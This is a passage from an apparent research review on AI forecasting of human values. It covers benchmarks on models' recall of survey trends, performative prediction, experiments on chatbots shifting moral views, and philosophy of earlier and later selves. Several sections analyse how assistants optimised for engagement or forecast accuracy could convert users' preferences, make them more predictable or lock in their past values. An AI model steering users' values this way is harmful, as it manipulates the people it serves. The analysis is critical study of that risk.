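| Llama 3.1 8B, China | 46.5 | 53.1 | 77.4 |

Llama improved the most on these questions, by 31 points, and it gained 34 points on questions that were not in its training data. But these gains are measured against a model that was not given each group's previous answer, and the main results do not include the score for simply repeating that answer.

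*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses a different data set but gives a rough idea of how high that score might be. It compares older and newer answers to the same survey questions in 72 countries. Its figures imply that the most common answer stayed the same in about 74% of cases, often over much longer periods than the five or six years here. The most common answer may change more often in small social groups than in whole countries, partly because fewer people answer. Even so, some of the scores around 80 may be only a little better than copying the earlier answer, and Llama's 53.1 may well be worse.

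News events seemed to help only when the researchers chose them carefully. Without the extra training, Qwen3-14B scored 67.3 for China when given only the previous answers. Adding three relevant events raised the score to 72.2, but adding three random events lowered it to 49.6. A system that uses news to forecast its users' values could have the same problem, since most news has no lasting effect on what people value.

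### Do models know how countries have changed?

Daryani and colleagues asked four models from 2026 to estimate how each country's population would answer ten survey questions, sometimes naming a year, and placed the estimates on the same two-axis map as the survey results. Those national results had been public for years, so the study tests recall more than forecasting.

| Model | Distance from latest survey | Share of change captured | Reversals reproduced |
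|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 45% | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 56% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 68% | 0 of 6 |

The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so all four models estimated countries' current positions reasonably well. They were worse at describing how countries reached those positions. The third column gives the median for the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, such as Germany, Brazil and Turkey. Every model underestimated how far these countries had moved.

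Six countries had clearly reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The four models therefore had 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. They reproduced a sharp turn at the right time in seven cases, but in three of those the movement was too small to count. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 had Zimbabwe turn back at the right time but move only 19% as far as it actually did.

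Nearly all of the countries moved toward more secular values and more self-expression over the period. The models may have applied a moderate version of this trend to every country, which would explain most of these errors. A model that did this would understate change in the fastest-moving countries, miss reversals, and exaggerate change in stable countries. All four models exaggerated change in the four countries that had barely moved.

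Daryani and colleagues tested whether each model predicted a country's changes at the right times. They compared the predicted changes between surveys with the real ones, then shuffled the order of the predicted changes and compared them again. If a model reproduces only the general trend, shuffling should make little difference. In the main test, shuffling made no significant difference to GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.6-Plus, even though Qwen3.6-Plus captured the largest share of the change. It made Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 less accurate, but only Gemini's result held up in every version of the test.

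The models' knowledge of current values may also be outdated. When the question named no year, the survey closest to their answers was on average from 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7.0 years (Claude) older than the latest one. These figures probably exaggerate the lag, because small random errors in where a model places a country will sometimes put its answer closer to an older survey than to the latest one, and there are no later surveys to offset this.

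### How often would the old survey have been good enough?

Saha and colleagues looked at individual questions instead of a summary map. Their benchmark has 10,360 pairs of survey results from between 1985 and 2022, each pair covering one question in one country in an earlier and a later year. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to estimate what percentage of people chose each answer in each year.

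Saha and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of answers by how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other, as a share of the scale's length. In Bangladesh, for example, 70% of people said in 1996 that army rule would be "very bad", and 39% said so in 2018. The average answer moved by about 0.76 points on a scale from 1 to 4, which is three points long, so the change is 0.76 / 3, or about 0.25. They call a change of 0.20 or more very strong, and one of 0.03 or less stable. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so comparing only the most common answers would have shown no change.

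They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the real result. The same standard can be applied to the simplest forecast, which repeats the older survey's result. That forecast's error equals the change between the surveys, so it is accurate only when the change is smaller than 0.10. The table compares it with two of the models' estimates for the newer year, calculated from the published results.

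| Real change | Share of pairs | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.4 | Repeating the older survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 24% | 76% | 88% | 100% |
| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 53% | 67% | 82% | 100% |
| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 19% | 53% | 68% | 0% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 4% | 44% | 58% | 0% |
| All pairs | 100% | 66% | about 80% | 77% |

Overall, GPT-5.4 was only slightly more accurate than a forecast that repeated the old results, and the other five models were less accurate. The test also favoured the models in two ways. The newer results had been published before the test, so the models' training data may have included them. Saha and colleagues also removed the quarter of questions on which each model seemed to have the least knowledge of the country. However, they did not give the models the older survey, which might have made the forecasts more accurate.

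The comparison also depends on the cut-off. Repeating the old survey result gets none of the 23% of pairs with large changes right, and these matter most to anyone worried about outdated values. GPT-5.4 got more than half of them right. The ideal forecaster would depart from the old result only when a large change is coming, but that requires knowing in advance which pairs will change a lot.

The models were not good at telling stable pairs from pairs with very strong changes. For stable pairs, they predicted a noticeable change 30% to 36% of the time. For very strong changes, they gave the same answer for both years in 10% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. When their answers differed, the predicted change was usually in the right direction but typically only 26% to 40% as large as the real one.

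The models predicted the direction of large changes much better on some subjects than on others. They were right 94% of the time on one survey's questions about family, but only 45% to 52% of the time on democracy, social inequality and work, which is about chance. Accuracy also varied by region. In the World Values Survey data, the models were about equally accurate for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa when attitudes were stable. When attitudes had changed a lot, the models were accurate for both years in 35% of Western cases but only 16% of cases from the Middle East and North Africa, a gap that testing only on stable attitudes would miss.

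### Are newer models better?

The six models in ChronoCulture include two from OpenAI, which allow a rough comparison over time. GPT-4o, from 2024, estimated both years accurately for 56% of moderate changes and 14% of very strong changes. GPT-5.4, from 2026, did so for 66% and 20%.

GPT-5.4 also gave identical answers for both years less often than GPT-4o. But when its answers differed, they captured a smaller share of very strong changes than GPT-4o's (26% against 36%). These percentages are hard to compare because they exclude identical answers, which were more common with GPT-4o. It is therefore unclear whether the newer model predicts change better or mainly estimates each country's typical views better.

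None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which Underwood and colleagues included in their benchmark of historical writing. The results for Yi 1.5 34B and Llama-3.3-70B are weak evidence of what such a model could do. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are more relevant, but those models answered without being shown the surveys.

### Why does it matter if a model forgets a public survey?

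Memory may seem an unfair test of a forecaster. A person can predict elections well without knowing past results by heart, because she can look them up. An AI system with a search tool could do the same with the World Values Survey. Daryani and colleagues also point out that a model may have learned a country's history without being able to reproduce it when a prompt names a year.

The failures matter most for systems that rely on what a model learned in training. Researchers already use language models to simulate survey respondents, and an assistant that has little information about a new user may rely on assumptions about the user's country. If those assumptions are out of date or understate how fast the country is changing, the errors carry over into any forecast based on them.

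Suppose that support for some value in a country has been rising by one percentage point a year and now stands at 50%. A model's picture of the country is six years old, so it puts support at 44%. It also captures only 55% of the real pace of change. Its forecast for ten years from now is

$$44 + 10 \times 0.55 = 49.5\%.$$

If the trend continues, the real figure will be 60%, and extending the trend would have predicted it exactly. Repeating the latest survey result of 50% would also have been slightly more accurate than the model's forecast. The model correctly describes support as rising, but its forecast is lower than today's figure.

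Because of leakage, a good score on these tests would be less informative than a bad one. If a model can't describe a change that has already happened and been written about at length, there is little reason to trust its unaided predictions about the next one.

Language models made better group-level predictions when they were given each group's previous answer, and the social scientists who used past data were more accurate than those who did not. It is still unclear whether a language model given the survey history can beat a no-change forecast or a straight-line extrapolation, because the studies with the largest gains did not report those comparisons.

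The eighth wave of the World Values Survey, which had not been released when Saha and colleagues wrote their paper, could be used to test how well language models forecast value change. Developers could give current models the results of the first seven waves, record their forecasts for the eighth before it is published, and compare their accuracy with that of the two simple rules.

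## What if the system changes the values it predicts?

An AI assistant forecasts that a user will care more about security a year from now, so it suggests safer investments and insurance and plans quieter holidays for her. A year later, she does rank security higher. The forecast was correct, but we can't tell from her answer whether the assistant's suggestions and plans changed her or she would have changed anyway. Checking for noise and leakage doesn't resolve this, because the change is real and the forecast came first.

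### Forecasts that make themselves true

Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a prediction that affects the part of reality it is about. This effect can make a forecast wrong. If an assistant predicts that a user will soon lose interest in novelty and suggests new hobbies in response, she may stay interested.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) separates two goals that are the same when predictions don't affect outcomes. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that result from its own use. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that would result from its own use.

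Suppose 20% of users would come to rank security above self-direction if the assistant never acted on a forecast. When it acts on a forecast of p, the share becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. The developer starts with a forecast of 20% and finds that 30% of users switch. After retraining, the forecast is 30% and 35% switch. Repeated retraining converges on a forecast of 40%, and 40% switch. This predictor is stable and perfectly calibrated, but half of the switches would not have happened if the assistant had not acted on its forecasts.

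More testing of the same kind would not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true results. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for a stable predictor find one that maximises the true error.

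Training a system to minimise its forecasting error has a different drawback, because it would reward the system for making its users more predictable. In the example above, the expected Brier score is 0.20 + 0.1p. The calibrated forecast of 40% scores 0.24, while a forecast of 0% scores 0.20, although 20% of users still switch. The 0% forecast gets the better score because it leads fewer people to switch, which makes the outcomes more uniform.

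### Eight objectives for one user

Carroll and colleagues' framework, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), describes how a system's actions can change the preferences that it serves. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions with a single reward function. A DR-MDP has five parts:

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. T gives the probability of each next pair of world state and state of mind, given the current pair and the system's action. R<sub>θ</sub> scores actions from the point of view of someone in state of mind θ. The framework doesn't specify which state of mind's scores should count.

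Carroll and colleagues use the example of a user called Bob to illustrate the difficulty. At each step, a system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state of mind. In that ordinary state, Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

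If Bob scores each step by how he feels at the time, showing him the theories at all three steps gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives only 30. A system that maximises his moment-to-moment satisfaction will therefore convert him, against his initial wishes. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have a similar objective, because they count each click as the user makes it.

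The table shows what the system does under each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in a single step |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves ordinary Bob alone, but keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is |
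| Myopic reward | Bob's now, ignoring later steps | Same as for initial reward |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of Bob, chosen by the developer | Depends on the version chosen |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had at each step without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his mind would have developed | Nothing |
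| ParetoUD | Those of every version of Bob, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Nothing |

The initial reward objective can cause value lock-in, in which values stop changing because a system keeps reinforcing an earlier version of them. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later returns to his ordinary state of mind, the system will convert him again. Asking him regularly for new scores may not help, because a converted Bob will ask for more of the same. This objective can also change people. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that serves his original ambition turns him into an unhappy poet.

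The last three objectives protect Bob, but they can be too cautious for other people. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she would hate now but be glad of once she had started. Those three objectives would leave her on the couch. Nobody can tell Diana's case from Bob's by the numbers alone, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

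All three objectives also require the developer to know how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from this baseline. A developer who has only observed people using the system has no record of the baseline.

### A value model can fit well and still hold people back

Tomašev and colleagues' simulations show how well such influence can hide. As described earlier, their assistant stores a model M of the user's values V and updates it at a rate λ. But the assistant also affects the user, by pulling her values toward M with strength α. Her values also adapt, at a rate w, to E, the values that would suit her present social environment. Leaving out friends and random exploration, Tomašev and colleagues write

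$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V-M).$$

Suppose the environment changes at a constant speed v. After a while V and M change at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. Setting dM/dt equal to v gives

$$V-M = \frac{v}{\lambda}.$$

Setting dV/dt equal to v as well, and replacing M − V with −v/λ, gives

$$E-V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

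Both results match the paper's derivation, but only the second contains α. If v = 0.01 and λ = w = 0.1, the assistant's model is always 0.1 behind the user, however strongly the assistant influences her. The user is 0.1 behind her environment when α is 0 and 0.6 behind when α is 0.5, so in the second case the assistant keeps her values 0.5 behind where they would otherwise be.

A developer can measure the user's values and the assistant's model of them, but not the values she would have had without the assistant. The gap between the two measurements is 0.1 in both cases, and her values change at the same rate. Adding 0.1 to the stored value would make the assistant's estimate exact in both cases.

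The user's behaviour gives no warning either. In the simulations, people use the assistant less when its model doesn't match their values. With the default settings, they use it about 95% of the time when the gap is 0.1, whatever α is. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because people keep relying on an assistant that suits them while both fall behind the world around them.

A close fit can even be a sign of strong influence. In another version of the model, institutions adapt to people's average values while outside forces push the environment forward. If institutions adapt at a rate of 0.1 and the push is 0.01 per step, everyone's values move by 0.005 per step when α is 0, but by only 0.0014 when α is 0.5. The gap between user and model shrinks from 0.05 to 0.014, so the assistant seems more accurate because it has slowed the change in everyone's values. This is closer to lock-in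 than the first version, where values lag behind but keep moving at full speed.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate the effects of real assistants. In the model, every pull is proportional to distance, so nobody reacts against an assistant's influence. The model applies a single α to all values and users, gives everyone an assistant, and leaves out generational replacement through births and deaths. It also assumes that adapting to the environment benefits people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to earlier values could protect people if, for example, society were turning against human rights.

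The most important assumption for testing is that the assistant pulls people toward their own past values. It might instead pull them toward values chosen by its developer. The paper also models this case, in which the assistant's model settles somewhere between the user's values and the developer's. That leaves a gap that a test could detect, unless the user already agrees with the developer.

### Do conversations with AI shift people's values?

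Experiments show that AI conversations can shift people's answers about what matters to them, but the shift doesn't always last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city. Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

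After each dilemma, participants filled in part of Schwartz's values questionnaire. Those who had just talked to a model gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement and power, relative to social ones. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI, the difference was close to zero. The whole session typically took less than half an hour.

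An assistant that asks about a user's values right after a conversation could therefore record a temporary effect of that conversation as a lasting value. Because the comparison group also read AI text, the study doesn't show how either group differed from people who had no contact with AI.

Effects lasted longer when researchers instructed the AI to argue for a moral view. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One reasoned from moral rules and the other from the best overall consequences. Immediately afterwards, each group favored its own chatbot's principles more than the other group did, by 0.90 standard deviations for rules and 0.98 for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may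 have remembered their earlier answers rather than adopted new principles.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports effects after two weeks, in a study of 53 people. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings that started above 5 fell on average from 7.48 to 6.98 and were 6.81 two weeks later, while those that started below 5 rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and were 4.67 two weeks later.

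As with life satisfaction, extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway, which would push both sets of ratings in the directions that the chatbot argued for. Average ratings barely changed for scenarios that participants hadn't discussed in moral terms, but those averages started near the middle of the scale, where upward and downward movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out movement toward the middle as the explanation.

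Shifts in political opinion also fade only partly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a language model for nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinions. The longest-lasting effect that Tomašev and colleagues mention is from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and others, in which short AI dialogues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

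Together, these experiments provide good evidence that an AI system can influence the answers used to score its forecasts, but much less evidence about lasting values. The one study that measured broad values after neutral conversations found an effect that disappeared within the session, though daily use might keep renewing it. None of the experiments tested whether an assistant with memory holds people to their earlier values, the mechanism in Tomašev and colleagues' model.

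### What could withholding the assistant show?

Researchers can separate a system's influence from other causes of change by withholding the system from randomly chosen users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. About half agreed to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, and a browser extension blocked more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The difference was 0.16 two weeks after that group could use AI again.

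The study didn't measure values, but a company could use the same design to test a value model. It would record a forecast for every user, withhold the assistant from half of them at random, and later ask everyone the same questions. Suppose the model forecasts that 40% will come to rank security above self-direction. If 40% of those with the assistant switch but only 20% of those without it do, the forecast was accurate only for people the assistant could influence. If 40% switch in both groups, the model predicted a change that would have happened without the assistant.

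Group averages could hide some of the influence. If half of the users were becoming more traditional and half less so, an assistant that held everyone to their past values would make little difference to the average. The company should also compare how much individual changes vary in each group. Noise makes these changes look larger, but with random assignment the noise should be about equal in both groups, so a difference between them would still be evidence of influence.

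Taking the assistant away from existing users may reveal its influence sooner than giving it to new ones. In Tomašev and colleagues' basic model, with the numbers used above and α = 0.5, a user who loses the assistant recovers half of the lost ground in about seven steps, while a new user takes about 49 steps to lose half the ground she eventually will. Existing users are also worth studying because, according to Zhao and colleagues, people who don't use AI are becoming harder to find. In their trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

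The model's steps don't correspond to days, though, and two weeks is probably too short to detect slow changes in values. A longer trial would be hard to run. In the two-week study, 14% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. Of the two-week group members who finished, 19% had broken the rules. Everyone who took part had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study may have missed heavily dependent users.

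The effects may also be small. A trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in a single comparison. Surveying people several times would reduce that number.

Studies that observe people for longer without random assignment can lose participants and leave cause and effect unclear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 37% responded. The study links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being, but people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to AI companions more.

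Researchers also have to decide what people should do instead of using the assistant. Some people who gave up AI in Zhao and colleagues' study took their questions to friends, relatives or coworkers, who can also influence values. A company interested only in the effect of its value model could let everyone keep the assistant and switch off the value model for half of them. This experiment would be easier to continue for a year or more, but it wouldn't measure how the conversations themselves influence values.

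Neither design would detect an influence that reaches everyone. People without an assistant still have friends, employers and politicians who use one. If assistants slow value change across a whole society, as in the version of the model where institutions follow people's values, values will change slowly in both groups and the comparison will miss most of the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to withhold the assistant from whole communities, or introduce it later in some places than in others.

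## When earlier and later selves disagree, whose values count?

Even with a perfect forecast of a user's values, an AI assistant would have to decide whether to act on her current values or her future ones. If it knew that she would care less about equality at 60, for example, it could prepare for the change, ignore it or help her resist it.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. His ideals later fade, and he asks her to consent.

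Normally, someone who has received a promise can release whoever made it. We make exceptions when something clouds the recipient's judgment, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold. But the Russian is neither addicted nor confused. Unlike Margo, whose case Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about, he can still judge his life as a whole, and he now judges it differently.

Parfit suggests that the wife might still think her husband can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man and her husband is now only that man's "later self". On Parfit's view, a person's survival over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. He claims that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible, but not that it proves her right.

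The young man's forecast was correct, and he used it to defeat his later wishes. Someone else with the same forecast might have kept half the land in case he wanted it later.

### Serving the present self

One answer is that people can only act on the values they have now. Someone who saves for old age does so because she already cares how she will live then. On this view, an assistant should help the young Russian bind himself, and its value model is correct if it describes what he values today. A forecast of his later values is useful only as a warning about what he will try to do.

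The objection is that this neglects a person whose needs we can foresee. Suppose a man of 30 doesn't care at all how he will live at 70. If only his present desires give him reasons to act, he has no reason to save, even though he knows he will badly want the money later. Shemmer discusses Parfit's version of this objection in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* and accepts part of it, agreeing that the reasons we will have later sometimes carry weight now. Philosophers who base reasons on desires disagree about whether present desires alone can explain why those later reasons carry weight.

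It can also be hard to tell what someone's present values are. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda, also an atheist, has a profound experience in front of a Michelangelo sculpture and converts. She is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her request expresses her real values.

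A system could predict both requests correctly, but on Pettigrew's account its value model would still be wrong if it recorded Bill's request as a new value.

### Serving the later self

The later self will have to live with the results, which seems a good reason to favor its values over the earlier self's. People often reason this way when they tell themselves "I'll be glad I did it".

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks when expecting to be glad of a choice is a good reason to make it. It seems to be a good reason for someone choosing between finishing a paper and going to a film. But a 14-year-old thinking of having a child can also predict that she would love the child and be glad she'd had it. Her prediction would probably be correct, but it still seems a bad reason to have a child at 14.

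Harman sets aside cases where the later approval is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, such as a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices. The young mother's gladness has neither fault. It is reasonable to be glad that someone you love exists, even if your life would have gone better without them. But before she conceives, she has no child to love and so doesn't yet have that reason, which shows that a preference can become reasonable later even if it isn't reasonable now.

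Harman contrasts this with beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so it may make sense to adopt now what a better-informed later self will believe. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom we love, and that changes. The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child at 25, so an assistant that aimed only for her later approval could get it whichever choice she made.

People may also approve of a situation because they have given up on the alternatives. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because people adjust their wants to what they think they can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Similarly, if an assistant shows a user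 only low-paid jobs and correctly forecasts that she will lose interest in better ones, her contentment doesn't show that the assistant has served her well.

The same problem affects nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. A nudge passes one test of legitimacy if the people it affects judge it legitimate. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern about this test: someone may approve of a nudge only because it led her into an experience that changed her values.

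Approval can favour the worse option even when nothing is wrong with the later preference. Pettigrew imagines a cafeteria with two menus, each starting with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The table adds numbers to his example, where a higher number means the diner would like the dessert more.

| Menu | Rating of lemon sorbet | Rating of chocolate ice cream | Dessert served |
|---|---|---|---|
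| First | 8 | 9 | Sorbet |
| Second | −9 | −8 | Ice cream |

Diners who choose the first menu will wish they had the other dessert, while those who choose the second will be glad they didn't get the sorbet. The first menu is still better, because its diners love what they eat. We should judge a choice by how highly each possible later self would rate what she gets, not by whether she would prefer it to the alternative.

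A system that serves the later self therefore needs a separate forecast for each option. A forecast is correct if it matches the rating the user would give after choosing that option. But she will choose only one, so her rating can never test the other forecasts.

### Serving all the selves together

Pettigrew's own theory, the Aggregate Utility Solution, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, much as a chief executive decides for a company. She scores each option a by taking a weighted average:

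$$U(a)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(a), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Here U<sub>i</sub>(a) is how highly her self at time i would value the result if she chose a, and α<sub>i</sub> is the weight she gives to that self. If the result is uncertain, she multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the products. She takes the probabilities from her present beliefs alone, because these can already take account of what she knows about her past and future beliefs. Pettigrew argues that her present values can't take account of her past and future values in a similar way, so she has to combine the values of her different selves directly.

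Take his example of Aneri, who is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She would value the conservation job at 6 throughout. Her past and present selves value police work at only 2, but people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects to value it at 18 later. If she gives her later self a weight of α, police work scores

$$2(1-\alpha)+18\alpha = 2+16\alpha.$$

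This is more than 6 only if α is greater than 1/4. The table shows the score for police work at different weights, and what that score would be if she came to value the work at only 12.

| Weight on later self | Score if later value is 12 | Score if later value is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

At a weight of 0.3, Aneri's choice depends on the forecast. She should join the police if the later value will be 18, but not if it will be 12. At 0.2 or 0.5, both forecasts lead to the same choice. Even if she knows the later value will be 18, she can't choose until she has set the weight.

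Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and later values can reward her for giving up. Suppose an activist values her oppressive society at 2. She can make it slightly better, which would raise its value to 3 for her past, present and later selves. Or she can do nothing and learn to approve of the oppression, so that her past and present selves still value the society at 2 and her later self values it at 6. With equal weights, improving the society scores 3 and giving up scores (2 + 2 + 6) / 3, or about 3.3.

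Pettigrew calls such conclusions monstrous in some cases. He considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values. He also proposes giving more weight to selves with stronger connections to the present self. These are selves that share more of its memories, beliefs or values, and past selves whose sacrifices it benefits from. A later self therefore counts for less the more its values differ from the present self's.

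In a 2022 review of Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Susanne Burri objects that his theory's rational requirements hardly restrict how much weight people give to the values of their earlier and later selves, so they give little practical guidance. She discusses Fernando, who can commit part of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money, partly because his present values are closer to him. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri suggests that Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better.

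This reversal is also a good test of our reaction to the Russian. If a young conservative had made his wife promise never to let him give away his land, and he later wanted to give it to the peasants, fewer of us would want her to stop him. Some of our sympathy for the young socialist may come from agreeing with him, which a theory about selves doesn't explain.

The weights also change as the person changes. The young Russian gives most weight to selves who share his socialism, and the older man can give most weight to selves who share his conservatism. Both could apply the theory correctly and reach opposite answers. His wife, or an assistant in her position, would still have to decide whose weights to use.

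Even with agreed weights, a forecaster would have to put every self's values on a common scale, which is difficult if people change what they mean by a given rating. The choice can also depend on how much detail the options include. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child scores 2 when the options specify only whether one becomes a parent, but 0 when they also specify whether the child will be an introvert or an extrovert. Not adopting scores 1 either way, so the added detail reverses the choice. He proposes describing the options in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about.

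On this theory, a correct forecast would therefore give the right value for every self under every option. The weights aren't forecasts, so later answers can't confirm them.

### Serving an idealised self

Perhaps neither self is a good guide, because each lacks information. According to full-information accounts, such as Arneson's, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought about them clearly.

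*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts from a case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposed extending this idea to humanity as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Three things would make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

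- spread, when the person could come to want any of several things;
- muddle, when the person's wishes conflict, such as wanting a banana only when there isn't one;
- distance, when the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

Distance and spread would weaken the case for pursuing a goal much more than the case for preventing an outcome. If the wishes were too unpredictable, the AI would have to stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing.

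Yudkowsky also warned against applying the idea to friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people extrapolate badly and are too keen to interfere for someone's own good. He thought a superintelligence would need different precautions. But if an assistant forecasts its user's values only slightly better than it would by assuming her last answer still holds, it has at least as much reason to be careful as a friend.

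The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single idealised self could have all the information these theories require. To compare two lives fully, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of living in a closed religious community may be not knowing what other lives are like, so someone who has lived many lives can't experience that one as its members do. Letting her live each life in turn, without memories of the others, only postpones the problem, since she must eventually remember them all to compare them.

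Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that gaining all the experience an idealised self is supposed to have could turn a person into someone else. The idealised self might have a different personality and different concerns, and it is unclear why its opinion should have authority over the actual person. The same difficulty arises in Yudkowsky's example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could design a safe AI. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise the people he might become. Different versions of Fred would probably design different AIs.

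One reply is to ask what the idealised self, acting as a good adviser, would want the actual person to want. This stops an expert's tastes from replacing a beginner's, but it leaves Rosati's question about authority unanswered.

The objections are weaker when the person lacks only a fact or two. If Fred sees inside the boxes and then asks for box B, the forecast was correct. But a forecast about a fully informed self can only be tested against a stand-in for that self.

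### Can people value an experience before they have it?

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary people face a similar gap in knowledge. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having one would be like for her, so she can't decide whether to have one in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be. The experience may also change what she values.

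Paul suggests that people can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. This avoids having to predict its value, but it doesn't help someone who is both curious and afraid of being miserable.

Pettigrew's reply is to treat the unknown value as one more uncertainty. Suppose that, based on what parents like her report, a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she would come to value parenthood at 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −5. The expected value is

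$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 4.$$

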